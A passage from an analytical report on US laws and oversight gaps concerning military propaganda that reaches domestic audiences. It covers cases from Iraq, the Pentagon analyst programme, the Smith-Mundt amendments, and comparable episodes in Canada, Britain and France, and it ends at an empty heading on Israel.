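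Some intelligence officials told Ricks that the exaggeration helped the administration tie the war in Iraq to the organisation behind the September 11 attacks. None of the documents Ricks quoted measured its effect on American opinion. One called the Zarqawi programme "the most successful information campaign to date", but the evidence officials offered was that Iraqi tribes had turned on Zarqawi's followers.

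### Paid stories in Iraqi newspapers

A separate programme used a contractor, the Lincoln Group, to place articles in the Iraqi press. On 30 November 2005 the *Los Angeles Times* revealed that American troops were writing the articles and that the company was having them translated and paying Baghdad newspapers to run them. The newspapers presented them as independent journalism. The stories were broadly factual but left out whatever reflected badly on the United States or the Iraqi government.

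The articles reached the Iraqi readers they were meant for, but those readers did not know who the sponsor was. Some editors apparently didn't either, since the company's people sometimes posed as freelance journalists. The scandal was that the American government was placing articles in Iraq's press without disclosing its role while also paying to train Iraqi journalists in independent reporting. Wire services or websites could have carried the articles back to the United States, but the scandal did not depend on this.

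Critics saw the payments in Baghdad as a possible breach of a restriction described in the Roadmap. The Roadmap stated that policy and an executive order restricted PSYOP from targeting "American audiences, our military personnel and news agencies or outlets". The payments looked improper only if the last phrase covered all news outlets rather than just American ones. The narrower reading is more likely, because the broader one would have stopped PSYOP troops from dealing with any newspaper anywhere, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan.

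The official reviews cleared the programme. In March 2006 military officials said that an inquiry by the command in Iraq had found no breach of policy. In October the Pentagon's inspector general concluded that using a contractor and newspapers for PSYOP was lawful, but faulted the records for one of the contracts. The reviews settled whether the military was allowed to hide its authorship, but not whether doing so was wise.

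Rear Admiral Greg Smith, former chief spokesman for American-led forces in Iraq, defended the practice at the 2009 conference. He said that hiding the source gave the military a chance of reaching people who would ignore anything from the American government, and that full disclosure would make its work much less effective. That may well be true of a single article, but once the programme is public, Iraqis have a reason to suspect any favourable report about the Americans, including the honest ones. The *Common Dreams* article recommended clearly attributing all public diplomacy, whether the audience was "in Iowa or Islamabad". This would also have protected American readers, since an accurate label can stay on a story when it is republished.

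### Retired officers on American television

The Pentagon's programme for retired officers targeted Americans from the start. On 20 April 2008 David Barstow reported in the *New York Times* that since 2002 the department had been cultivating former officers who appeared on television and radio as military analysts. The newspaper had sued to obtain some 8,000 pages of records. About 75 officers took part. Officials gave them private briefings, talking points and trips to Iraq, and called them "surrogates" and "message force multipliers" in internal documents. Many worked for military contractors or advised them, so they had a business reason to keep their access.

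The Pentagon meant to reach Americans and did. Viewers knew the speakers were former officers, but usually not that the Pentagon had supplied their arguments or that they might have a stake in military contracts. This was neither spillover nor replay. It was also not redirection in the strict sense, because the programme was run by the public affairs office, which is supposed to address Americans. The method did resemble the Roadmap's proposal to spread abroad the views of sympathetic third parties, whom foreign audiences would find more credible than American officials.

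The Pentagon suspended the briefings within days. In January 2009 its inspector general's office found no wrongdoing, but it withdrew the report in May because of errors. In July GAO concluded that the Pentagon had clearly tried to win favourable coverage of its war policies, but had not broken the ban on covert propaganda. GAO found no evidence that the department had paid the analysts for their commentary or tried to conceal its contacts with them, but it raised concerns that some analysts might gain an advantage in winning military contracts. A second inspector general's report, in late 2011, found that the programme had complied with the department's rules.

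GAO's reasoning shows how narrow the ban is. In 1987 it had condemned the article on Nicaragua because the writer was a paid consultant and government staff had worked on the text. The television analysts received access instead of fees and spoke in their own words, so their commentary legally counted as their own. Analysts who fear losing that access may still behave much like paid ones.

The Office of Strategic Influence had angered the public because its foreign stories might reach Americans. The analyst programme presented the Pentagon's arguments to Americans every night, and the intent test did not prevent this because it restricted PSYOP, not public affairs.

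### What the 2012 amendment changed

Congress restricted military spending on domestic propaganda in 2009, but it later loosened the rules for the State Department and the civilian broadcasters through the Smith-Mundt Modernization Act. The act began as a separate bill in 2012, and Congress then added it to the annual defence authorisation bill, which became law on 2 January 2013. Its inclusion in a defence bill probably encouraged the later belief that it concerned the military.

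Until then, the amendments of 1972 and 1985 had barred the domestic release of most material made for foreign audiences. The new law allows the State Department and the Broadcasting Board of Governors, which oversaw Voice of America and similar stations, to supply such material to people in the United States on request and to charge the reasonable cost of doing so. The twelve-year wait still applies to older material. The law also makes clear that neither agency has to avoid a medium, such as social media, just because Americans may see what it publishes there.

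The ban on using the two agencies' funds "to influence public opinion in the United States" remains. Negotiators from both chambers explained in the conference report on the law that the broadcasters could answer requests but could not syndicate their programmes through American media to build an audience. The law therefore sets another test based on intent, this time for civilian agencies.

The broadcasters' parent agency, later renamed the U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM), may not pursue an American audience. Its *Smith-Mundt Guidelines* (2019) explain how staff should comply. When they pay to promote a post on Facebook, they have to exclude users in the United States. They should switch off news alerts in apps offered through the American app store, or make users opt in. If an American station asks for a regular supply of programmes, staff should refuse, but the model letter of refusal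 adds that the station can download programmes from the website and broadcast them continually.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Public Diplomacy* (2012) set out the arguments while the bill was before Congress. Supporters considered the ban unenforceable, since Americans could already find the material online. They also believed it hampered legitimate work abroad, because officials who feared breaking the law avoided platforms that Americans used. The State Department sometimes had to prepare separate versions of the same information for foreigners and Americans. Supporters also argued that Americans were paying for the broadcasts, and that Congress and the public could supervise them better if they were free to see them.

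Opponents saw a contradiction in allowing the material into the country while forbidding its use to influence Americans, because the purpose of public diplomacy is to influence. They regarded the ban on release as one of the few tangible checks on government persuasion, and feared that the agencies would begin to focus more on Americans than on foreigners. The Congressional Research Service also noted that the bill referred to older provisions on the use of private media, which could be read as letting the agencies go beyond filling requests and actively distribute material at home where private media were inadequate.

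The case for the amendment is stronger for material that names its sponsor, as Voice of America does, because the old ban on such material mostly kept Americans from examining what their government was telling people abroad. But the opponents were right that the amendment removed a rule outsiders could check, since it is much easier to establish that an agency distributed a film in Ohio than that it did so to influence Ohioans.

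### Did it legalise military propaganda at home?

Congress amended the Smith-Mundt Act without repealing it and gave the Pentagon no new power to direct propaganda at Americans, although the amendment is popularly said to have done both. The section reproduced in FindLaw's *Clarification on domestic distribution of program material* covers only the State Department and the broadcasters' board, and expressly excludes the rest of the federal government.

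The remaining dispute is whether the Act ever applied to the Pentagon. In MountainRunner's *No, the Smith-Mundt Act does not apply to the Defense Department* (2023), Armstrong argues that it never did. The Act and its amendments name the State Department, USIA and the broadcasters, and in more than a decade of research Armstrong had found no sign that Congress meant to cover anyone else. The negotiators of 2012 agreed, writing that the change did not apply to other agencies because "the initial ban was also not applicable to them". Their statement cannot prove what Congress meant in 1948 or 1972, but it fits the wording of the earlier laws, and no one has produced comparable evidence that the Act covered the Pentagon.

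The Defense Department and other agencies had nevertheless considered themselves bound by the restrictions, according to the Congressional Research Service. A Pentagon lawyer's memo of August 2006, which MountainRunner describes as the only known legal review of the question, helps explain why. The lawyer acknowledged that the Act was addressed to USIA and the State Department, but listed it first among three restrictions "applicable to the Department of Defense" because it showed "a strong aversion by Congress" to influencing a domestic audience. This reasoning treats the Act as evidence of what Congress dislikes, which is weaker than a legal prohibition. Armstrong thinks the memo should not have included the Act.

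The other two restrictions the lawyer cited were the covert action law and the bans on "publicity or propaganda" that Congress attaches to spending bills. The memo's main argument was that an agency may do only what Congress has authorised and funded. Congress had funded information operations abroad and a public affairs office to inform Americans, but never information operations aimed at Americans, so the department "lacks the authority to engage in domestic influence operations". This conclusion does not depend on the Smith-Mundt Act, so the 2012 amendment did not change it.

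The amendment may still have changed how the military behaved. According to Armstrong, its main purpose was to stop Pentagon lawyers from citing the Act as a reason to avoid work abroad. Planners now had one less mistaken reason to avoid websites and social networks that Americans might see. If they became bolder, more of their material would have reached Americans by accident, though deliberately targeting Americans remained unlawful. But the Pentagon had already been running news websites for foreign readers since at least early 2005, and it expanded the network in 2008.

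## US rules against military propaganda at home, 2009 to 2026

Most US rules against military propaganda at home are limits on spending. The simplest, Section 2241a of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, dates from October 2009, three months after GAO cleared the Pentagon's programme for retired officers. It bars the Defense Department from using its funds "for publicity or propaganda purposes within the United States" unless a law specifically authorises it. Later laws deal with secret operations, reports to Congress and the risk that Americans will see material meant for foreigners.

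### The spending bans

Section 2241a is a single sentence and defines none of its terms. "Within the United States" presumably refers to where the audience is, since Army PSYOP troops at Fort Bragg in North Carolina produce material for foreign audiences and nobody suggests that Congress outlawed this. The exception for authorised spending allows recruitment campaigns, which another statute requires.

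A similar ban covers the whole federal government. Congress has included it in appropriations laws since 1951, according to *There Are No Federal Funds for Propaganda*, a guide by the American non-profit Protect Democracy. The version for the 2026 fiscal year applies to money spent "directly or indirectly, including by private contractor". Unlike section 2241a, which is permanent, this ban lapses unless Congress renews it.

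GAO has had to work out what counts as "publicity or propaganda". It objects to material that is purely partisan, glorifies an agency or official, or hides the agency's role in producing it. In 2005, for example, it faulted the Department of Education for commissioning a media analysis that examined, among other things, whether news coverage portrayed the Republican Party as committed to education.

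The test for hidden authorship matters most for influence operations. GAO applied it in 2015 to the Environmental Protection Agency, which had written a message for supporters to post from their own social media accounts. The supporters could see who had written it, but their followers could not. An agency that arranges for readers to pass on its message without a label therefore can't defend itself by saying that those readers knew the source. But in this case and Protect Democracy's other examples of covert communication, the agencies wanted Americans to see the messages. The examples therefore leave open what happens when an unlabelled message for foreigners reaches Americans by accident.

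In 2015 Congress also barred the Pentagon, under section 2241b, from paying for tributes to the armed forces at sporting events, though teams can still hold them at their own expense. Spectators could easily have mistaken a paid tribute for the team's own idea, and GAO's test for hidden authorship is meant to prevent that kind of misunderstanding.

Officials who break the government-wide ban may also violate the Antideficiency Act, which forbids agencies to spend money that Congress has not given them. Spending on a purpose Congress has prohibited counts as spending money it has not given. An official who knowingly and wilfully breaks the act faces a fine of up to $5,000, up to two years in prison, or both. Agencies must discipline those responsible, with penalties up to dismissal, and report violations to the President, Congress and the head of GAO. But somebody first has to establish that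 the spending had a domestic purpose, which is difficult when the operation is secret.

### Secret operations after 2019

The covert action law exempts "traditional military activities" from its approval and reporting rules. When Congress wrote the exemption in 1991, it had mainly wartime operations in mind, so it was doubtful whether anonymous posts in a country at peace would qualify.

In December 2019, Congress resolved doubt about the legal status of clandestine military operations in the information environment. Under section 1631 of that year's defence authorisation act, such an operation "shall be considered a traditional military activity". The definition covers operations in which the American role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly", which is almost the same wording as the definition of covert action. It also includes operations far from any fighting if their purpose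 is influence or deterrence. Either the President or the Secretary of Defense can authorise them.

Chesney (2019), a law professor, explained in *Covert Military Information Operations and the New NDAA* that an operation that meets this definition is no longer covert action in law, so it needs no presidential finding and does not go through the covert action reporting system. Chesney also objected to the word "clandestine", since these operations may hide only their sponsor. But Congress needed a word other than "covert" because it was exempting these operations from the covert action law.

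The exemption also meant that the 1991 ban on covert action intended to influence American opinion did not cover these operations. The general bans on propaganda spending still applied, but they were not written for secret operations and had no special reporting system.

Congress did provide some oversight by requiring the Pentagon to brief the armed services and appropriations committees every quarter on significant operations, including all clandestine ones. Chesney thought Congress was probably wrong not to require faster notice, since it already required notice within 48 hours for sensitive military cyber operations. He was less troubled by the military's new role, because foreign governments were already spreading false information among Americans and some part of the US government had to respond. That is a reasonable argument for letting the military act, but not for making its secret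 campaigns easier to approve than the CIA's. DeVine notes that Congress can also be unsure which committees should oversee military operations that resemble covert action.

In December 2022, while the Pentagon was reviewing its own clandestine accounts, Congress added section 398 to the U.S. Code. It requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours after a command starts a new MISO plan or changes the scope of an existing one. The notice must describe the objectives, target audience, methods, staff, cost and desired outcome. An annual report must include the audience and cost again, and explain how the command distributed the material.

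Section 398 also restored a ban on Pentagon funding for any clandestine MISO "designed to influence" the political process in the United States, American policies, the opinions of "United States persons", or media that American organisations produce for them. The term "United States persons" usually covers citizens and permanent residents wherever they live. A secret campaign aimed at Americans living in Manila would therefore break section 398, even if section 2241a did not apply because the audience was abroad. An openly sponsored campaign aimed at Californians would not break this ban, because it would not be clandestine, but it could violate section 2241a.

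### Back to PSYOP

A Department of War memo brought back the name PSYOP in December 2025. Section 398 still refers to "military information support operations" (MISO), but the change did not weaken it because the memo treats the two terms as interchangeable. Staff may still write "MISO" when they quote a law. The memo also ordered a revision of the department's 2016 instruction on these operations and called for full implementation by 30 September 2026, the end of the fiscal year. DefenseScoop (2025) described the change as one of many Pentagon rebrandings under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

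The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 ISO En Bloc 1*, a list of amendments to the next defence bill, includes a proposal for a third name. Representative Trent Kelly's amendment would replace "military information support operations" with "Psychological and Cognitive Warfare" in the statutory list of special operations activities. If Congress changed the name there but not in section 398, the ban would be tied to a term the military no longer used. A court would probably treat the activities as the same, but a planner looking for a loophole could argue that the ban no longer applied. Congress could prevent this by changing the name in both sections.

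### Foreign audiences only, except in emergencies

The statutes leave most of the detail to military doctrine, and the latest version is not public. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Pubs* (2025), a chart of current manuals, lists the MISO manual as Joint Publication 3-53, but only people with a military access card can open current manuals through the chart. The 2014 edition, the Joint Chiefs' *Joint Publication 3-13.2*, is public and describes the process in detail. The newer manual may contain limits that outsiders cannot see.

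A broader manual, *Information in Joint Operations* (JP 3-04), followed in 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service, the military now deliberately uses what its activities communicate, as well as messages. A naval patrol, for instance, can reassure an ally, and Americans will see it on the news. Under the 2014 doctrine, such an action counts as MISO only if its primary purpose is to influence attitudes and behaviour. The restriction to foreign audiences therefore covers a leaflet about the patrol but usually not the patrol itself.

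The 2014 doctrine protects Americans mainly by defining MISO as "directed against foreign TAs" (target audiences). The 2010 rule against targeting US citizens was more direct. When troops who conduct MISO help a civilian agency at home, the doctrine calls the work civil authority information support, which covers "public information and safety messages" after domestic security incidents as well as natural disasters.

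Commanders request these forces through the same process as for any other contingency, but they do not write a MISO programme. Active-duty soldiers can do the work until reservists relieve them. A separate directive lets commanders respond immediately when civil authorities ask for help and lives or property are at imminent risk. Security incidents are the riskier part of this exception because official messages after a riot or an attack could more easily move from safety instructions into opinion.

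### How a post for Manila wins approval

Suppose that Pacific Command wants people in Manila to support joint patrols with the Philippine coast guard. (Breaking Defense's *Goodbye INDOPACOM* reports that the Pentagon restored this older name for Indo-Pacific Command.) Its planners want to publish a post in English about fishermen who returned safely because of a patrol. Under the 2014 doctrine, they cannot simply publish it.

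A command first needs an approved programme. It sends a proposal to the Joint Staff, which passes it to the Pentagon's office for special operations. That office reviews the proposal and consults other departments. In peacetime the under secretary for policy makes the final decision. Only the official who approved the programme can later change its audience. After approval, the command still needs a separate order before it can begin.

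Section 399 of the U.S. Code, also added in December 2022, prohibits the Secretary of Defense from authorising an information operation intended to affect a country without fully informing the chief of the American mission there. For an operation aimed at the Philippines, that is the ambassador in Manila. The statute does not give the ambassador a veto, but under military doctrine the ambassador may restrict military information support operations in peacetime. Nobody has a comparable role on behalf of Americans at home.

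Next, analysts study how open the audience is to influence and whether it can do what the command wants. An audience can be as broad as a country's population or as narrow as the prominent citizens of one village. Here the analysts might choose adults in Manila who read the news in English. This is sensible because English is an official language of the Philippines, but it also makes the post easy for Americans to read. Writing the post in Tagalog would reduce the spillover but not end it, since California has a large Filipino community.

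The planners must also state their aim as a behaviour they can observe. The doctrine's example is "TA [target audience] reports insurgent activity to local authorities". For a social media campaign, sharing a post is an obvious equivalent because shares are easy to count, and nothing in the published process rules it out. But a command that measures its success by shares encourages the behaviour that will spread the post to people in the United States.

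Specialists then write the post as part of a series, test whether members of the audience understand and accept it, and submit the series for approval. Their unit's commander reviews the series first, and it then goes through the staff to whichever officer has authority to release it. Under the doctrine, that authority should be held at the lowest practical level so that messages are not out of date when they appear.

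The 2010 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual, updated in 2011, had the Pentagon's General Counsel review every proposed plan and programme. The 2014 edition leaves the General Counsel out of its list of responsibilities and has commanders take advice from their own staff lawyers. Its section on American law discusses two statutes, one on copyright and one on covert action, but omits Section 2241a, the ban on domestic propaganda, which was then five years old. The General Counsel may well have continued to review programmes, and the manual describes its list of legal issues as incomplete.

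The programme also determines whether the post names its sponsor. According to the 2014 edition, leaving out the name could bring an operation under the covert action law. That risk has been much smaller since 2019, because the new law exempts these operations. The same act gave the principal information operations advisor the job of setting standards for attribution.

Before releasing the post, the planners coordinate with public affairs officers so that the two staffs' messages don't conflict. If the post is anonymous, this coordination can unintentionally mislead people. Someone in California could hear a Pentagon spokesman praise the patrols, then see a similar claim on what looks like an independent Filipino page and take it as confirmation.

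After a post is published, assessors use polls, focus groups, intelligence and public sources to check whether people in Manila responded as the command hoped. The assessment phase in the published doctrine has no step for counting Americans who saw the post. Planners must weigh the risk of unintended effects, and a careful officer could include exposure at home, but the doctrine does not specifically require it.

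### The post reaches California

Suppose a woman in Manila shares the post with a cousin in Daly City, near San Francisco. The cousin passes it on to several thousand followers, and a local news site repeats the story without knowing who wrote it.

On the usual reading, the command has not broken either spending ban, because it spent the money to influence people in Manila. Section 398 puts the same intent test into statute. The command has not broken that section either, even if the post was clandestine, because it did not design the operation to influence Americans. The 48-hour notice was due when the plan began, and the post's arrival in California does not require another unless the command changes the plan's scope.

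The only rule that deals directly with Americans' exposure is section 397 of the U.S. Code, added in 2019. It makes the principal information operations advisor responsible for "a rigorous risk management process" to reduce the risk that US persons will see "information intended exclusively for foreign audiences". This goes further than the intent test because it applies even when nobody meant to reach Americans. But it requires only a process, with no limit on exposure and no instructions for what to do once a post has spread. The word "exclusively" also leaves it unclear whether the rule covers material written for a worldwide audience.

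None of these statutes specifically requires anyone to notice when an operation reaches Americans. The advisor must supervise efforts to reduce that risk, but does not have to find out how many Americans saw a post. Congress receives a description of the audience an operation was meant to reach, but not the audience it actually reached. The 2019 act also required the Pentagon to choose an independent office to measure the "impact" of its information operations. That office could count American readers, but the law does not require it to.

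Other reporting requirements also do not specifically call for a figure on exposure at home. The Federation of American Scientists' *FY2020 NDAA Reports or Studies* lists an annual report on the Joint MISO Web Operations Center, which supports online influence work. In 2022 Congress demanded an inventory of the Pentagon offices running influence operations through cyberspace and a review of how well the department supervised them. These measures could show legislators who runs the operations and how much they cost.

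Section 398 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress promptly, as far as practicable, about any "unauthorized disclosure" of a clandestine operation. The Pentagon would have to tell the committees if an official leaked the command's role in the Manila post, but this requirement would not apply if a million Californians read the post without learning who wrote it.

The statutes do not require the command to do anything next, such as deleting the post, labeling it, correcting the news site or telling the cousin in Daly City who wrote it. The advisor's process might require some of these steps, and commanders can take them voluntarily. The published military rules contain nothing as specific as the requirement that USAGM's staff exclude users in the United States when they pay to promote a post.

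The legal position changes if the command begins to use the American audience. An officer who republished the cousin's post from an official account to build support among Californians would be acting for a domestic purpose. If the post still hid its source, it would look very much like covert propaganda. Protect Democracy points out that even a like or a retweet can count as spending public money, because GAO recognises no minimum amount when enforcing similar restrictions. If the command redesigned a clandestine campaign to keep reaching Californians, it would also violate section 398. The legal outcome is much less clear if the officers see the American audience figures, are pleased with them and carry on as before.

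The military can measure audiences. In Afghanistan, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, one PSYOP task force had a detachment of social scientists, media analysts and other specialists who combined opinion surveys with intelligence about the enemy. Few Americans would want soldiers studying their reading habits, even to protect them from military propaganda, but a command could measure its American audience without identifying anyone. Many platforms give account holders a rough breakdown of their audience by country. These figures would not count people who saw screenshots or read the news site, but they would distinguish a post with a handful of American views from one with mostly American readers. The advisor could then judge whether the steps to limit exposure were working, and Congress could ask for the results.

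## Military influence work and home publics in Canada, Britain, France and Israel, 2020 to 2024

Canadian officers planning for the pandemic in April 2020 concluded that they could conduct information operations (the Canadian military's term for PSYOP, deception and related work) among Canadians. They had no equivalent of the American statutes and relied on a vaguely worded policy, a few unapproved drafts and habits learned in Afghanistan.

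### Canada's pandemic plan

On 8 April 2020 the Canadian Joint Operations Command, which runs military operations at home and abroad, sent its units an information operations annex to the orders for Operation Laser, the military's pandemic mission. Boudreau (2022), in *The Rise and Fall of Military Strategic Communications at National Defence 2015-2021*, quotes its objectives, which were that Canadians be "deterred from participating in Civil Disobedience" and that the military reinforce their compliance with health measures. Units had to conduct "village assessments", approach religious leaders and prepare to deploy portable radio stations and loudspeakers mounted on vehicles. The army later found that it could not legally use the radio stations in Canada because it had no licences for them.

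Canadian military planners worried that lockdowns had caused a "real and perceived loss of freedom" and that anxious people would behave irrationally, according to VICE's *Conspiracy theorists are salivating over a Canadian military psy op report*. They were also preparing for prison riots, looting and mass infection in First Nations communities, so some planning for unrest was reasonable. But the annex also told units to counter false information "regardless of their provenance or intent", whether it came from a hostile government or a Canadian who was honestly mistaken about the virus. Nobody had asked the military to do this. The Canadian command had written its own objectives, whereas American PSYOP troops helping after a disaster at home take their themes from a civilian agency.

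General Jonathan Vance, the chief of the defence staff, heard about the annex on 19 April and ordered a stop to it the next day. Some senior officers at national headquarters did not learn of it until June. In July Vance ruled, apparently only by word of mouth, that the military would not conduct information operations at home except to defend Canada against an armed adversary.

Some work had already begun. In Toronto, a "precision information targeting team" monitored social media and took an interest in the Black Lives Matter movement. PSYOP staff prepared information material and amplified other departments' messages. Soldiers who doubted that they could lawfully collect information on Canadians contacted David Pugliese, a reporter at the *Ottawa Citizen*, who published the story in July. A review by the military's intelligence command found that the headquarters and two subordinate groups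 had unknowingly broken some of the rules for intelligence work. The reviewers also had difficulty connecting the reports on Black Lives Matter to the pandemic mission.

Vance asked Daniel Gosselin, a retired major-general, to find out how the command had issued the annex. Gosselin, who had three weeks, found no evidence that anyone had carried out unsanctioned activities. In June 2021, however, the CBC reported that the campaign to influence public opinion had continued after Vance shut it down. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, though they may differ partly because they defined the campaign differently. Neither supports the belief, popular among opponents of lockdown, that the army manipulated the country into obedience. VICE describes a small team that briefly planned an operation, and most of the troops on Operation Laser were helping in care homes and remote communities.

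### The rules staff thought applied at home

The main authority for the annex was a policy on joint information operations that Vance and the deputy minister, Jody Thomas, had signed in April 2018. The policy relied on the Crown prerogative, the powers the executive holds without a statute. According to the policy, the defence mandate conferred this prerogative, so the military could use information operations in "all defence activities and operations", including operations in Canada. The policy did not rule out deception or coercion at home. Boudreau considers this claim about the prerogative a serious misunderstanding, since cabinet ministers traditionally exercise it.

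Staff also relied on draft "concept" papers, which had colour graphics and forewords by senior officers. Many were not marked "draft". One, on information operations, proposed abolishing the distinctions between kinds of target because "There exists only targets". None of the papers was ever approved, but they shaped what staff believed they could do.

Gosselin concluded that the command had "loosely interpreted" the 2018 policy and "liberally interpreted" the prerogative. In *Military leaders saw pandemic as unique opportunity to test propaganda techniques* (2021), Pugliese quotes Gosselin's finding that support for such operations was "clearly a mindset that permeated the thinking at many levels" of the command. Rear Admiral Brian Santarpia, its chief of staff, had called the pandemic "a learning opportunity for all of us".

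Boudreau disagrees with Gosselin about the policy. He thinks the staff followed it and the fault lay with those who had written and signed it. Boudreau is a former military public affairs officer, so he is not neutral in a dispute between public affairs and operational staff, but the wording supports him. The policy covers all operations and expressly mentions Canada, so applying it to a pandemic does not require a loose interpretation. Gosselin has the better case on supervision, because the same policy made the Strategic Joint Staff in Ottawa responsible for overseeing information operations, yet Santarpia saw no need to check the annex with anyone above the command.

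Later attempts to write a clearer rule also had problems. The last version of the concept paper said information operations at home were "strictly prohibited" unless the chief of the defence staff directed otherwise, but that this did not prevent the military from using specific capabilities to support government initiatives in Canada. An officer could have read that as allowing the same activities as long as they were not called information operations.

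### The wolf letter

In September 2020, army reservists in Nova Scotia practised using a loudspeaker by playing wolf howls during an exercise. They also forged a letter from the provincial government warning that grey wolves were loose in the area. A member of the forces told VICE that the letter was a prop for other soldiers on the exercise (*Military incompetence unleashed a wolf psyop on unsuspecting Canadians*).

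The letter was not marked as training material. A soldier found a copy, believed it, photographed it and sent the picture to his spouse, who shared it with friends. The letter spread online, and residents called local officials, who had to deny the story publicly. A public affairs officer told Global News that the letter was "not meant for public consumption". VICE reported that Harjit Sajjan, the defence minister, ordered the army to pause this kind of training until an investigation had finished.

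The Ottawa Citizen's *Military propaganda exercise that caused panic about wolves on the loose* reports that the investigators blamed the affair on incompetence and on soldiers acting without authorisation. The person responsible for the letter had no training in psychological operations, and more than two-thirds of the unit also lacked it. A wider army review found that the doctrine for influence work dated from 2004 and that commanders had no course on how to use their influence staff.

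The letter's spread was entirely spillover, but it frightened more Canadians than anything the pandemic planners are known to have done. Printing "for exercise purposes only" on it would probably have prevented the episode.

### Public affairs and "ethical influence"

During these two episodes, the department was planning a lasting change to its public affairs branch. In a 2018 staff college paper, Jay Janzen, soon to be the military's senior public affairs officer, argued that the branch should move from informing Canadians to "ethical influence", which had to be truthful, transparent and helpful. Boudreau points out that Canadian PSYOP is also supposed to be truthful and attributable, and that commanders would authorise it only if they thought it helpful. The three conditions therefore do not distinguish public affairs from PSYOP. They also let the military decide what is helpful, which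 people in a democracy usually disagree about.

The branch spent more than $1 million training about 40 people, mostly public affairs officers, in audience analysis and behaviour change. It also drew up an organisation chart that placed PSYOP staff under public affairs. The *Ottawa Citizen* reported the plan on 2 November 2020, and Vance ended the project three days later. Laurie-Anne Kempton, the civilian head of public affairs, wrote to her staff that Canadians "must know that they are not targets".

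In June 2021 Thomas and Lieutenant-General Wayne Eyre, then acting chief of the defence staff, issued a directive responding to all four reviews of the year's missteps. They admitted that "insular mindsets" had eroded public confidence and said that expanding public affairs into influence work was incompatible with government communications policy. The department gave the directive to selected journalists on the day Parliament rose for the summer. The department promised a revised information operations policy by November 2021 but had not finished it by April 2022.

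The Canadian military's collection of information about Canadians remains contentious. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, an independent watchdog, accepted that the military may lawfully gather publicly available information online for intelligence purposes, but found that the military's policy did not sufficiently address the risks to Canadians' privacy (Bronskill, 2026, *Spy watchdog flags privacy risk from military's online intelligence activities*).

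### Britain's 77th Brigade

In 2015 the British Army set up the 77th Brigade, a unit of regulars and reservists whose work includes information warfare. An order of 24 March 2020, the day after Britain's first lockdown began, deployed some of its personnel around the country to help counter a "disinformation threat" linked to Covid-19. *Mission creep*, by the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, describes the order, which was released under freedom of information law. In April 2020 General Nick Carter, the chief of the defence staff, told a televised briefing that the brigade was helping the Cabinet Office to tackle false rumours.

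The dispute is over whose posts the soldiers were reading. Big Brother Watch's *Inside Whitehall's Ministry of Truth* (2023), which drew on scores of freedom of information requests and a whistleblower from the brigade, alleged that troops had spied on the British public, contrary to senior generals' claims. The whistleblower described "sentiment analysis" of how people viewed the government's handling of the pandemic. Forces News' *Army 'monitoring of UK citizens' social media posts' to be investigated* (2023) reported the allegation that soldiers had collected British citizens' tweets about Covid-19 and passed them to the Cabinet Office.

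The whistleblower also said the unit dealt with the legal difficulty of monitoring people at home by letting staff treat a profile's owner as a possible foreign agent unless the profile gave a real name and a British nationality. If this is accurate, the restriction protected very few people, because most social media users do not state their nationality.

Ben Wallace, the defence secretary, said the claims were under investigation. A government spokesperson said the units dealing with disinformation had used publicly available material to understand trends, and had neither targeted individuals nor restricted anyone's ability to debate. This does not contradict much of the allegation. The whistleblower's complaint was that the army should not have been measuring political opinion at home. To study trends in British opinion of the government, soldiers would have to read what British people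 write, even if they singled no one out.

The campaigners have stronger evidence about the system as a whole than about the army's part in it. Law Gazette reported that counter-disinformation units had flagged posts by Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge and prominent critic of lockdown. Several civilian teams were part of the same effort, so this does not show that soldiers flagged his posts. The account of sentiment analysis rests largely on one anonymous witness, though the released order confirms that the brigade was working on the subject in Britain.

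Law Gazette also reported the campaigners' claim that the units lacked a proper legal basis. According to Big Brother Watch, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee had complained in December 2022 of an "erosion of oversight" because the government refused to let it scrutinise bodies such as the Counter Disinformation Unit. Much the same gap in oversight had let the Information Research Department try to influence British opinion decades earlier.

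During the pandemic, the brigade redirected some of its influence work to the British public, but only the first half, studying the audience. There is no good evidence that it went on to the persuasion that normally follows by sending the public covert messages.

### French accounts in Africa and the doctrine of 2021

On 15 December 2020 Facebook announced it had removed 84 Facebook accounts, 14 Instagram accounts and a small number of pages and groups that originated in France. Their operators posed as local people, mainly in the Central African Republic and Mali. They praised the French military and criticised Russia, whose mercenaries and advisers were competing with France for influence in the region. Facebook linked the network to "individuals associated with French military" but did not say the army had ordered the operation. The armed forces ministry said it was studying the findings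 and could not yet say who was responsible.

About 5,000 accounts followed the French pages, 1,600 had joined the groups and 200 followed the Instagram accounts. Facebook removed two Russian networks at the same time, and found that the French and Russian operators had befriended, criticised and tried to expose each other. *More-Troll Kombat* (2020), a study of both sides by the social network analysis company Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, found that some of the French accounts said they opposed fake news but used fake identities to fight it. This tactic could easily backfire, because exposing the accounts let Russia's supporters truthfully accuse France of deception.

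The known audience was African, so this was neither redirection nor a documented case of spillover into France. However, many of the posts were in French, and people in France, including members of the Malian community in Paris, could have read the public Facebook pages. Facebook's figures do not show how many of the followers lived in France.

Ten months later, France published the main elements of a military doctrine for online influence, which it calls *lutte informatique d'influence*. The doctrine covers operations to detect and counter attacks on the information space, support official communication, gather intelligence and deceive an adversary. Presenting it on 20 October 2021, Florence Parly, the armed forces minister, said the armed forces would not conduct information operations on French territory or destabilise a foreign state by interfering in, for example, its elections. A separate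 civilian agency, Viginum, had been responsible since July 2021 for detecting foreign digital interference in French public debate.

The first limit would clearly rule out an operation like the Canadian annex, and giving the domestic work to Viginum reduces the temptation to use soldiers for it, which Britain did. But territory is an awkward basis for a rule about the internet. The doctrine makes sense only if "on French territory" refers to the people an operation is meant to influence, which brings it close to the American intent test. The doctrine sets no public limit on accidental exposure in France.

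The second limit, which protects people abroad, has no counterpart in the American bans on domestic propaganda. But it is narrow, and fake accounts that praised French troops in Mali without backing a candidate might well have complied with it.

### Israel's campaigns during the Gaza wars

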